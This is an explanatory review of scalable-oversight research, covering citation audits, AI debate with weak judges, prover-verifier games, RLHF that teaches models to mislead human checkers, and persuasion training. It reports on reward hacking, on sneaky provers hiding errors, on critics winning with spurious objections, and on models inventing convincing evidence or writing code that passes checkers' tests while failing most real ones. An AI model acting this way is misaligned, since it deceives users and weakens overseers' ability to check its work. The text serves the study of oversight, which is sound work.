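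Repeating one test on the same product gives better evidence of change. When the BBC repeated its own ratings of assistants, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% to 37%. The AI company Oumi tested Google's AI Overviews for the New York Times using 4,326 searches. Search Engine Land reported that accuracy rose from 85% to 91% between October 2025 and February 2026, as Google moved to a newer model. But among the correct answers, the share that the linked pages didn't fully support rose from 37% to more than half. Google objected that the test questions contained errors, according to TechRepublic's *Google AI Overviews*. If the results are right, the links became less useful for checking the answers.

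### Support, accuracy and the reader

Citations can help people tell right answers from wrong ones only if right answers have better support. Agnoli and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4.1 grade the overviews against criteria written by doctors. They found no relationship between an overview's share of supported statements and its score for accuracy and completeness (correlation 0.01). Overviews without citations earned 40.4% of the available points, about the same as the 39.2% earned by those with citations.

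Automated grading is imprecise, which could hide a weak relationship. There was a slight one (0.06) among shorter questions. But omissions accounted for 89% of the accuracy points the overviews lost, and checking a link can't reveal a warning that the answer left out.

None of these audits can show whether a reader was misled. An unsupported sentence may be true, and a reader may already know better, ask a pharmacist or never open the link. To find out, researchers would have to record what people believed before and after reading the answer, and what they did next.

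## Debate experiments with AI models as judges

Unlike the citation audits, debate experiments record a judge's verdicts on answers that the researchers know to be right or wrong. But in many of them the judge is a weaker AI model standing in for a person, mainly because models are cheaper and faster. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) made about 5 million calls to AI models for *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, more work than any panel of people could have done. Training a model through debate also requires a verdict on every practice debate. And researchers can swap one model judge for another to see how much the judge's ability matters.

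An AI judge may be a poor substitute for a human one. The comparison of AI raters with students gave only weak evidence that both accept the same wrong answers. Carro and colleagues found that debate helped people correct their judgments but didn't help weaker models.

### Making the judge weaker than the debaters

If the judge could answer the question itself, we would learn little from the experiment about people who can't. One way to prevent this is to hide a text from the judge. Two debaters read a short story, and the judge sees only a question, two possible answers and the debaters' quotes from the story, which software confirms are real. The other way is to show the judge everything but use a less capable model as the judge. This judge is more like the gabapentin patient, who can open the dosing table but may not know how to apply it.

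Kenton and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer, using nine sets of questions and four models as judges. Debate beat consultancy on every set. However, consultancy was easy to beat because the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time, and a judge with no opposing argument to read tends to accept the consultant's answer.

Comparing debate with a judge that answers alone is a tougher test. Debate helped every judge except the weakest when the text was hidden, mostly by passing on information the judge lacked, but giving the judge the text worked even better. When nothing was hidden, debate gave the weaker judges little or no advantage, and on the text-only questions it made verdicts less accurate if the judge was the same model as the debaters.

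In a more realistic version, the model argued for the answer it thought was right. It chose correctly on 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the type. A lone consultant was about as convincing to judges when it had chosen the wrong answer as when it had chosen the right one. Adding an opponent made judges much better at catching wrong choices and somewhat worse at accepting right ones.

### A critic that is free to agree

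Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, changed the rules so that no model had to defend a position it assessed as false. One model, the proposer, answers a question. A critic reads the answer and says whether it agrees, and they then exchange two rounds of speeches. The judge sees the problem, the answer and the speeches, and decides whether the answer is correct. In the consultancy version, the proposer defends its answer without a critic.

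The questions were 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver works out a rule from a few example grids and applies it to a new one. Hidden tests or an exact solution determined which answers were correct. In each of five pairings, the debating model was better at solving the problems than the judge.

Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1, the average of a judge's scores for identifying right answers and for identifying wrong ones. Each score falls if the judge misses answers of that kind or mislabels others as that kind. A judge that accepted every answer from Anthropic's Opus 4.6 would be 60.8% accurate but have a macro-F1 of only 0.378.

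| Debater and judge | Task | Gain in macro-F1 over consultancy (points) | False acceptance, consultancy | False acceptance, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 61% | 33% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 49% | 22% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 70% | 47% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 42% | 42% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 38% | 43% |

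Debate helped in the first three pairings and made no significant difference in the other two. Elasky and colleagues report false acceptances as a share of all answers, and this share fell by 7 to 10 percentage points in the three successful pairings. The table shows false acceptances as a share of wrong answers, which fell by roughly 23 to 28 points. The judges rejected no more right answers than before, so they had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious. Opus 4.5 still accepted nearly half of the wrong answers.

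One programming problem shows how a critic can help. The task was to build a tree, a branching diagram of connected points, so that certain counts added up to a requested total. The proposer's program didn't reject totals that were too small to be possible. Without a critic, the judge reran the problem's examples, saw that the program passed them and accepted it. When there was a critic, it pointed out that a tree with three points must have a total of at least 5. The judge then asked for a total of 3, saw that the program produced a tree with a total of 5, and rejected the program.

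One independent critique, the critic's opening, helped the judges, but the speeches after it made no measurable difference. In the three successful pairings, judges that saw only the answer and the critic's opening reached the same verdict as judges that saw the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. Adding a second consultant who wrote and defended a separate answer did not help either, at least on the programming problems.

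### Two conditions for a useful critic

Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when two conditions hold. First, the critic must be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge is when it sees only the answer. In the two unsuccessful pairings, the critic was at best about as good as the judge. Every critic in the study was better at checking answers than at writing them, so that advantage alone isn't enough.

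Second, the judge must check what the critic says. Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus read a sample of the judges' correct verdicts and note whether the judge had checked anything itself. In the successful pairings, the judges did so in 91% to 100% of these verdicts after a full debate. For gpt-oss-20B, the share fell from 82% under consultancy to 31% under debate. In one case, the critic correctly said that a program failed when the input was zero. The judge wrongly replied that the code had a special rule for zero and accepted the program with 99% confidence.

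These conditions also suggest that debate is less useful to a stronger judge. When Elasky and colleagues replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with the larger model that had written the answers, the gain over consultancy fell from 14.0 points to 3.3, because the new judge did nearly as well without a critic as with one. With simpler instructions, the original judge also did better under consultancy, and the gain from debate fell to 7.3 points.

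Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule. Both conditions held in the three successful pairings and neither held in the other two, so the study can't show whether either alone would be enough. In every pairing, the critic and judge also came from the same model family, so they may share blind spots.

*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), an update from June, added three pairings on mathematics. Debate beat consultancy in two of them, including the gpt-oss pairing, which had gained nothing on code. But the gpt-oss pairing's judge did just as well when it saw only the answer (0.750) as it did with debate (0.746). Debate beat consultancy (0.682) in that pairing because the consultant's speeches made the judge worse.

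A reader of the update objected that macro-F1 favours judges whose verdicts are more evenly split between accepting and rejecting, which could inflate debate's scores. Elasky and colleagues calculated that this would account for about 1 point of the 14-point gain in the larger Qwen pairing on code. They also reported the average of the judge's accuracy on right answers and its accuracy on wrong ones, which an even split doesn't inflate. By that measure, the gains in the three original successes were 13 to 14 points.

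The update also casts doubt on how much checking the judges did. On code, the judge in the larger Qwen pairing had a recall (the share of cases it identified correctly) of 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. The critic tends to be wrong on harder questions, which explains some of the drop, but Elasky and colleagues think the judge was probably "rubber stamping". Their earlier figures fit this explanation, since the critics in the three successful pairings endorsed about 27%, 22% and 51% of the wrong answers and the judges accepted similar shares (33%, 22% and 47%).

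If the judge mostly copies the critic, debate protects the user only as well as the critic does. Debate could still help the gabapentin patient if the critic is better than she is at spotting a wrong dose. She would need separate evidence of the critic's track record, because she couldn't learn it from the debate.

### Working towards agreement

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) replaced competitive debate with collaboration. Two strong models that disagree look for the crux, the premise or step on which their disagreement depends. Each then reports its confidence and either keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They stop when they agree, or after five turns. The method is meant to leave a weak judge with only an agreed answer or one narrow point of dispute to check.

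The test used 620 expert-level multiple-choice questions on which two models had given different answers, one of them right. Weak judges were correct 62.1% of the time after this process, 57.0% after reading separate arguments from the two models, 49.2% after a debate, and 19.6% on their own. Picking one of the two models' answers at random would be correct 50% of the time, about the same as debate.

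The judges contributed very little to the higher score of 62.1%. The models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and the judges accepted the agreed answer 605 times out of 607. The score therefore mostly measures how often the models agreed on the correct answer by themselves. Anyone who knew which model in each pair was more accurate and always took its answer would have scored 64.6%.

When both models agreed on a wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap, the judge almost always accepted it. A person might find such agreement especially reassuring. The method also assumes that both models are honest, and it lost its advantage over debate when the judge was stronger.

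### Training models to debate

All of these experiments used existing models without training them further. Irving and colleagues, however, proposed debate mainly as a way to train models, and such training could teach them to argue more truthfully or just more persuasively.

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a small open model, Llama 3 8B, to debate copies of itself about short stories that the judge couldn't read. The judge was GPT-4 Turbo, which they had trained on human verdicts. Before that training, it agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time, although the consultant was right only half the time.

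The researchers sampled pairs of speeches for the same side of a debate and trained the model to write speeches more like the one that made the judge more confident in that side. Although the training never used the correct answers, the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. Training a consultant to persuade the same judge did not produce this improvement.

Showing the judge two opposing consultants' speeches together closed most of the gap between debate and ordinary consultancy, even though neither consultant had seen the other's argument. Much of debate's advantage therefore came from letting the judge hear both sides. However, the judge's accuracy rose with the debaters' skill but not with the consultants'.

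Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used stronger models at Google DeepMind and hid nothing from the judge. They studied reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit faults in the scoring instead of getting better at the task. When another model does the scoring, this means learning what makes the judge accept an answer, whether or not it is right.

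A model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a solution to a competition mathematics problem in the role of Alice, then criticised that solution in the role of Bob. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged eight times whether Alice's final answer was correct. If six of the eight verdicts were that it was correct, Alice scored 0.75 and Bob 0.25. Training improved the model in both roles while the judge stayed the same. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress.

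In the comparison runs, Alice had no critic. Her rewards kept rising, but her accuracy eventually fell as she learned to persuade the judge in ways unrelated to the mathematics. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. When Bob acted as critic, the judge largely kept its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones for much longer, and Alice's accuracy held up.

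Alice's peak accuracy on new problems was 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without debate and training on the answers. The 2-point gain is small and comes from four training runs with debate and three without. Kenton and colleagues emphasize how long the accuracy lasted more than its peak, because a developer with no answer key can't tell when to stop training. Some of the difference in how long it lasted may come from slower learning, since the debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate and only half of each batch to train Alice to solve problems.

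Two simpler remedies did worse than having no critic. Asking the judge to choose between two solutions led to faster reward hacking. Asking Alice to write in short numbered steps lowered her best accuracy and led to a steeper decline.

Rebuttals helped in one setting, where Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. This judge performed better when Alice could answer Bob's criticism. Her reply made no difference with the ordinary judge, which matches what Elasky and colleagues found without training.

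### Debaters that exploit the judge

A critic can exploit the judge too. In early runs, Bob's criticism had no length limit, and he soon won almost every debate, whether or not Alice was right. Kenton and colleagues prevented this by limiting his criticism to 50 to 150 words. They think that, with current models and rules, debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless something restricts them. However, a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain.

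Telling the debaters to be honest didn't solve the problem, because training rewards could override instructions. In most of the debate runs, Kenton and colleagues told Bob to confirm correct solutions, but his reward was higher whenever Alice lost. Early in training he often conceded, but by the end he rarely did. When the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers, training to win the debate soon taught her to solve the problems correctly.

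Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment, also on mathematics. According to Kenton and colleagues, the solutions became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections and reward hacking got worse. Wells and colleagues' model could already solve most of the problems before training, so they limited the length of its reasoning to hold it back. The Google DeepMind model, by contrast, still had much to learn.

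Debate training can therefore produce more right answers while the judge gets worse at recognising them. A patient using such a model might be less likely to get a wrong dose but no better able to spot one. She would probably see only the solution.

Kenton and colleagues also tested whether Bob's ability limited how well debate worked. They gave him a fixed set of solutions and used the correct answers to train him in two ways. He learned to classify the solutions reasonably well when rewarded for doing so correctly, but he improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict, perhaps because the judge's verdicts were too erratic to learn from or because it tended to stick with its initial verdict.

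## Training experiments tested on human checkers

Debate training can keep a model judge reliable for longer, but a solution that is easy for a model to judge may still confuse a person. Some researchers have therefore trained a model and then had people check its output. Two of these experiments differed mainly in what the training rewarded. In one, the model became much better at mathematics, and people checked its solutions as well as they had before training. In the other, people accepted many more wrong answers after training, even though the model had hardly improved.

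### The prover-verifier game, round by round

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) turned the game that Anil and colleagues had proposed into a training method for language models. The prover and verifier were both from OpenAI's GPT-4 family, but the verifier's initial training had used about a thousandth as much computing power. The problems were school arithmetic word problems, plus 100,000 similar ones that ChatGPT had generated. The prover trained on half of them and the verifier on the other half.

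Each round has four steps:

1. The verifier studies solutions whose final answers are known to be right or wrong, and learns to score the right ones higher. In the first round, the solutions come from the untrained prover, so the wrong ones contain ordinary mistakes.
2. The prover practises on its own half of the problems. An instruction puts it in one of two roles, with equal probability. In the helpful role, it tries to write a correct solution that the verifier scores highly. In the sneaky role, it tries to slip in a subtle flaw that changes the answer without lowering the score.
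3. The round ends when the sneaky prover's wrong solutions score as high as the helpful prover's right ones.
4. The researchers add solutions from both roles to the verifier's training material. Both models then start again from their original state.

The fourth step makes each round harder for the sneaky prover, because the next verifier is trained on the tricks that fooled the last one. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), training ends when the sneaky prover can no longer write wrong solutions that convince the verifier.

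The reward compares solutions to the same problem. If a helpful solution scores above the average for its batch, it gains the difference when its answer is right and loses it when its answer is wrong. The reverse applies to a sneaky solution that scores above average. Any solution that scores below average loses one point, whether its answer is right or wrong.

This puts being convincing ahead of being right, although the method is meant to protect people from convincing errors. Rewarding each role first for the correctness or incorrectness of its answer worked worse. The two roles soon developed different styles, and Kirchner and colleagues think the verifier could then learn to recognise the style instead of checking the mathematics.

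The results also depended on the verifier's size. When the verifier was a tenth of its usual size, training became unstable and the solutions degenerated into rambling. A verifier as large as the prover led to solutions that were accurate but hard to follow, perhaps because a prover can easily predict the mistakes of a verifier so similar to it.

### Forty-five seconds per solution

For comparison, Kirchner and colleagues trained the same prover only to get the right answer. It became good at the problems, but its solutions grew longer, and it began solving each question in several ways. Late in training, the solutions were largely unintelligible, even when the final answer was correct.

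The researchers then recruited 75 people to judge solutions from the different stages of training. Each person had 45 seconds per solution, with no calculator or scratch paper, and saw a balanced mix of right and wrong solutions, so accepting more of them couldn't by itself raise anyone's score. The researchers excluded four people who did no better than chance, which left 15,983 verdicts.

OpenAI reported that people took longer and made nearly twice as many errors when checking solutions heavily optimised for correctness than when checking less optimised ones. Their performance declined most on problems the model couldn't reliably solve, which are the ones readers most need to check.

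Over successive rounds of the prover-verifier game, people judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and in less time. By the end, they judged its solutions about as well as those of the untrained prover, which was much worse at mathematics. The game therefore preserved people's ability to check the model as it improved, but didn't make them better at checking than they were at the start.

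The near doubling of errors may overstate how many more wrong answers people accepted. The software labelled solutions by their final answer alone, but people were told to judge the whole solution. Someone who reasonably rejected a garbled solution with the right final answer would presumably have been marked wrong, so some of the extra errors may be rejections of this kind.

### If the deployed model is not the helpful one

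People got worse at checking the sneaky prover's solutions as training went on. OpenAI gives an example of how the prover's errors changed. In the problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. In the first round, the sneaky prover correctly put Shawna's age at 9 but then wrote that 5 times 9 is 36. In the third, it multiplied Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3, which made Shawna 15 and her father 75. Someone who knows their times tables would catch the first error. The multiplication in the third-round solution is all correct, so the reader has to go back to the question to find the error.

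The evidence for this decline is much weaker than the evidence about the helpful prover. It comes from a pilot study with ten people, who had a minute per solution and saw the rounds in order over about a month. Kirchner and colleagues call the pilot "potentially flawed" because practice or tiredness could have affected the results. Practice would normally make people better, so if the decline isn't real, tiredness is the more likely explanation. People still caught a fairly high share of the sneaky solutions.

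If the decline is real, the benefit of the training depends on which role the deployed model plays. The main experiment shows that people can spot the mistakes of a model instructed to answer correctly, but not that they can spot errors a model has learned to hide. The helpful and sneaky provers are the same network with different instructions, so a developer who releases the helpful one also releases whatever the network has learned about writing convincing errors.

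A reader couldn't rely on style to tell honest solutions from deceptive ones. Kirchner and colleagues trained a very small model to predict whether a solution came from the honest or the deceptive role. By the end of the first round it was almost always right, but throughout the last round it did little better than chance. This helps training because the verifier has to rely on the mathematics, but it also means that people can find the same tidy steps in a deceptive solution as in an honest one.

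The verifier is better protected against deception than people are because, unlike them, it trained on the sneaky solutions. A developer worried about deception could show users the verifier's score beside each answer. In further attacks limited to 8,000 training steps, new sneaky provers could fool the usual verifier until the fifth round, but none could fool a verifier ten times larger after the first round. The researchers describe these attacks as far from complete.

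### The accuracy cost of legibility

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that the game-trained prover solved about 60% of the problems, compared with about 80% for the prover trained only for correctness. Researchers call this loss of accuracy the legibility tax. OpenAI says training with the game produced half the improvement that training for correctness alone would have.

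The loss of accuracy could cancel the benefit to the user. Suppose people accept 15% of the wrong solutions from the game-trained prover and 30% of those from the correctness-only prover, because its solutions are harder to check. In 100 problems, the first prover gets 40 wrong and the second gets 20 wrong, so people accept 6 wrong solutions from each. The totals are equal whenever the second acceptance rate is double the first. On these rough figures, clearer solutions only make up for the extra mistakes, and the user gets fewer right answers.

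Higher accuracy can also come with less clear reasoning outside prover-verifier games. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave two small models the opening parts of reasoning written by 12 open-weight models and recorded how often the small models could finish the problem correctly. More accurate models tended to write reasoning that helped less (correlation −0.39). GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate model and came second to last on this measure. But Kimi-K2-Thinking, which was also among the three most accurate, came first.

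In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), people rated several kinds of reasoning text that researchers had used to train models. Text from DeepSeek-R1 improved the models most, but people found it the hardest to understand and the most tiring to read. Text that an algorithm had generated from correct steps was the easiest to understand but improved the models least. The raters judged clarity and weren't trying to catch errors.

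### Solving first and explaining afterwards

Kirchner and colleagues suspected that the prover lost accuracy partly because it had to work out the answer and explain it in the same text, with no separate space for rough work. They suggested letting one model solve the problem and training another to turn its working into a readable solution.

Kim and Lee first trained a solver, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, only for correctness, and did not train it further. They then trained a second copy of Llama 2, the translator, to rewrite the solver's working so that a smaller verifier could check it. Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if it ends in the same answer as the solver's. This is a much weaker requirement than reporting how the solver reached the answer, and a translation could meet it with an entirely different argument.

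The game otherwise works much as before. A sneaky translator learns to write convincing solutions with wrong answers, and the verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. Kim and Lee give the sneaky translator the correct answer so that it can avoid that answer.

| Model | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
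| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so almost no accuracy was lost. The ordinary game did far worse, which fits the loss that Kirchner and colleagues found. But Kim and Lee point out that their version of the ordinary game did not let the prover reason before writing its solution, which may account for much of the gap.

The translations generally became shorter and better organised, and the sneaky translator took longer to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first. None of this was tested on people, so neither result shows that a person would catch more errors.

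A translator also has to write up the solver's mistakes, and this solver was wrong 43% of the time. Kim and Lee acknowledge in their proof that when the solver is wrong, both translators have the job of tricking the verifier. Their training reward is meant to discourage this by penalizing the translator more for a wrong answer the more convincing it is. But an unconvincing translation gets a flat 2-point penalty. The translator writes four versions at a time, and the way the scores are scaled limits the penalty for a convincing one to about 1.7 points. The translator is therefore still better off making a wrong answer look fairly convincing. A patient reading such a translation of her dose might find it easier to follow without finding it any easier to reject.

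### Training on human approval

Chatbot developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate the chatbot's replies, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and developers train the chatbot to get high predicted ratings. If raters miss a certain kind of error, training doesn't penalize it, and the chatbot may learn to make it more often.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this makes people worse at checking. They used two tasks:

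- **Questions about a long text.** The model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or students, had three minutes to judge each choice with the text in front of them.
- **Programming problems.** The model wrote a program. Ten students who knew the programming language had ten minutes to judge it, and could run it on tests of their own.

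For the text questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other on the general preferences of chatbot users. For programming, they had too few human ratings, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for the problem. People in a trial run had mostly used a few simple tests to check programs, and this reward matched their verdicts almost as well as their verdicts matched one another.

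| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Checkers' errors, before and after | False acceptance, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, verdicts on arguments | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Text, general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models' answers were barely more correct after training. The false acceptance rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both times, so a change in the questions can't explain the rise. In the first row, people ended up with an error rate of 58.5%, which is worse than random guessing.

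Greater agreeableness alone doesn't explain the checkers' extra errors. Approving one more wrong program raises both approval and errors, while approving one more right program raises approval and lowers errors. On the programming task, approval rose by 14.3 points and errors by 14.4, so nearly all the extra approvals must have gone to wrong programs. In the first row, errors rose much more than approval did, so people must have been rejecting more right answers as well as accepting more wrong ones.

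Lack of effort doesn't explain it either. People used the full three minutes on the text questions both before and after training. On the programs, they spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests after training.

The model had invented evidence before training too, but people had often found it irrelevant or nonsensical. After training, its inventions were more convincing and its arguments more consistent. Its wrong programs had more tangled logic, so people relied on tests instead of reading the code, and the programs often passed the tests that people wrote. In one case, a program from the trained model passed every test the checker tried but only 26.8% of the official ones. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the official tests but failed the first test the checker tried.

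Wen and colleagues also trained models by rewarding correct answers. Accuracy improved, and false acceptance rose much less than with the other rewards. On the text questions, the arguments were generally unconvincing and people often said they were unsure. On the programs, people's confidence became a better predictor of whether they were right.

### A replication without the human test

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that bugs in the training set-up caused much of the effect. On the text questions, the reward models scored each argument without seeing the text it was about. The model in training saw only the first few hundred words of the text, which in 86% to 88% of cases wasn't enough to determine the answer. It could therefore still learn to sound right, but had little chance of learning to answer correctly.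 When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, the model learned to pick the same letter about 98% of the time.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with general preferences. They gave the full text to both models, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they went back to the shortened texts but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains most of the lost accuracy, but the older model or the lack of reasoning may have contributed to the original result.

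They didn't repeat the human test, which is an important gap because a model can become more accurate and harder to check at the same time, as Kirchner and colleagues' correctness-only prover did. People might still accept most of the 28% of answers that the new model got wrong.

*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They say that many companies can't afford to train on long texts and that real raters don't have time to check long articles. Some raters do lack the time, but a rater who skims an article still has more information about it than a reward model that is never given the article.

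The programming result is more reliable. The training setup truncated about a third of the problem descriptions and limited program length, which might have encouraged dense code, but Chandna and colleagues say they would be "somewhat surprised" if this explained most of the effect. The human verdicts in both tasks are still good evidence that a model can learn to fool people when its reward can't detect whether it is right, though they are weak evidence about how often ordinary RLHF has this effect. Zhu and colleagues found a smaller change in the same direction after preference optimisation, but their checkers were AI models.

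### Training for persuasion

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) trained models to change people's minds. Across three experiments, 76,977 adults in the UK discussed political issues with one of 19 models, for nine minutes on average, and rated their agreement with a statement before and after. Since most of the statements were opinions, the study can't measure false acceptance. But the researchers also had an AI model with web search rate the accuracy of 466,769 factual claims from the conversations, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers.

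In one method, a reward model learned from 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to change the person's opinion most. With open-weight Llama models, this moved opinions by a further 2.32 points on a 100-point scale and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points. Another method trained the models to imitate the most persuasive earlier conversations. It raised the share of accurate claims by 4.89 percentage points but didn't make the models significantly more persuasive.

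OpenAI's own training produced a bigger change. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and the share of its claims that were accurate was 12.5 points lower. OpenAI hasn't said what it changed, so the cause is unknown.

Persuasion depended more on the number of claims than on whether they were false. When the researchers told a model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive, so the false claims probably weren't what persuaded people. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, the chatbot made 22.1 checkable claims per conversation and 29.7% of them were inaccurate. That is about 6.6 false claims, compared with about 0.9 in the average conversation. Few people could look up 22 claims in nine minutes, so rewarding persuasion can leave less time to check each claim as well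 as produce more errors.

### Right answers and deceptive examples

The experiments differed mainly in whether the reward depended on the right answer and whether the checker used in training had learned from deceptive examples.

Kirchner and colleagues also tried a version of their game that partly separates the two. The prover had no roles and trained only to get a high score from the verifier, as in ordinary RLHF. After each round, the verifier learned from the prover's right and wrong solutions. The verifier became harder to fool in at least some tests, but people's accuracy didn't change significantly. This result comes from the same flawed pilot as the sneaky prover result.

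| Training | Did the reward depend on the right answer? | Did the checker learn from deceptive examples? | Effect on people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirchner, prover-verifier game | Yes | Yes | Checked as well as before training |
| Kirchner, correctness only | Yes | No checker | Nearly twice as many errors |
| Kirchner, verifier's score only | Only through the verifier | Yes, but none written to deceive on purpose | No significant change |
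| Kim and Lee, translator | Yes | Yes | Not tested |
| Wen, human approval | No, apart from two easy tests for programs | No | False acceptance up 18 to 24 points |
| Wen, correctness only | Yes | No checker | False acceptance rose much less |
| Hackenburg, persuasion | No | No | Opinions moved more, with fewer accurate claims |

The worst results came from rewards that didn't depend on correctness or tested it only lightly. Rewarding correct answers removes the incentive to mislead but doesn't encourage clarity. That may be why the two experiments that rewarded only correctness turned out so differently. Wen and colleagues' model had not learned to persuade, while Kirchner and colleagues' model had come to write in a style that people couldn't read. Using a verifier that has seen deceptive examples seems to move the model back towards solutions that people can follow.

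That explanation fits the table, but no experiment varied the two factors separately while testing the results on people in the same way. The tasks ranged from school arithmetic to politics, and the time limits from 45 seconds to ten minutes. The only good evidence that a prover-verifier game helps people comes from one set of arithmetic problems.

The game also requires problems with known answers, such as school arithmetic. Many of the questions people ask chatbots have no answer key, and experts might even disagree about the gabapentin patient's dose. Kirchner and colleagues hope that a model trained on problems with known answers would also write clearer solutions to other problems, but they trained on only one kind of problem and didn't test this.

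## Debate experiments with human judges

The first experiments with human judges found no benefit from debate, but later ones found that it helped. The most obvious difference is that the early judges could open the text being debated, while the judges in the first successful experiments could not.

In all of these experiments, the judge chooses between a right answer and a wrong one, so guessing gives 50% accuracy on average. A debate has a speaker on each side, so a judge can't raise their score just by tending to agree with what they're told. This makes accuracy a better measure than it is in studies where people accept or reject a single answer.

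### When judges could open the text

*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) used stories of about 5,000 words, most of them science fiction. Professional writers argued for the right answer or a wrong one and picked quotes to support it. Then 194 crowd workers had 90 seconds per question to choose between the two answers, which was too little time to read the whole story. Depending on the question, they were given the story alone, the story and the quotes, or the story, the quotes and the arguments.

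The workers did worst with the story alone and best with the story and quotes. Adding the arguments didn't help. In a survey afterwards, a quarter of the workers said they mistrusted the arguments, though these workers were no more or less accurate than the others.

The earlier experiment may hardly have been a debate, since the writers had not responded to one another. Parrish and colleagues added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). The judges were the better half of a pilot group, 16 people in all, and had up to five minutes for each verdict. With the story and quotes, they were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5%, and they abstained on the rest. When they also saw the arguments and counter-arguments, they were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%. When the researchers gave them more reason to abstain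 if unsure, they were wrong about 13% of the time with or without the arguments. Seeing the arguments made no statistically significant difference in any of these comparisons.

### When the text was hidden

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) used the same kind of question but didn't let the judges read the story. Nineteen people, most of them student debaters at New York University, served as both debaters and judges. The debaters had read the story and could quote short passages, which software marked as genuine. The judge could ask questions and decide when to stop, but lost a few points for each extra round.

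For comparison, the researchers devised consultancy, in which one person argued for a randomly chosen answer. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy (p = 0.04). The researchers estimated the best achievable score at about 92.5%, because some questions were ambiguous or had doubtful answers.

When GPT-4 argued instead of humans, debate no longer had an advantage over consultancy. Judges were right 78% of the time after a debate and 80% after a consultancy. GPT-4 often repeated quotes it had already used and rarely engaged with its opponent's points. It also argued badly for wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer, but 74% of the time when it defended the right one. Human consultants who defended the wrong answer fooled their judges 40% of the time.

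A few months later, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, found a clear benefit with AI debaters. GPT-4 Turbo wrote 16 versions of each speech, and the debater used the one that a model rated most persuasive. The 21 judges had come through several weeks of practice and a selection test. The results for people and for AI judges were:

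| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

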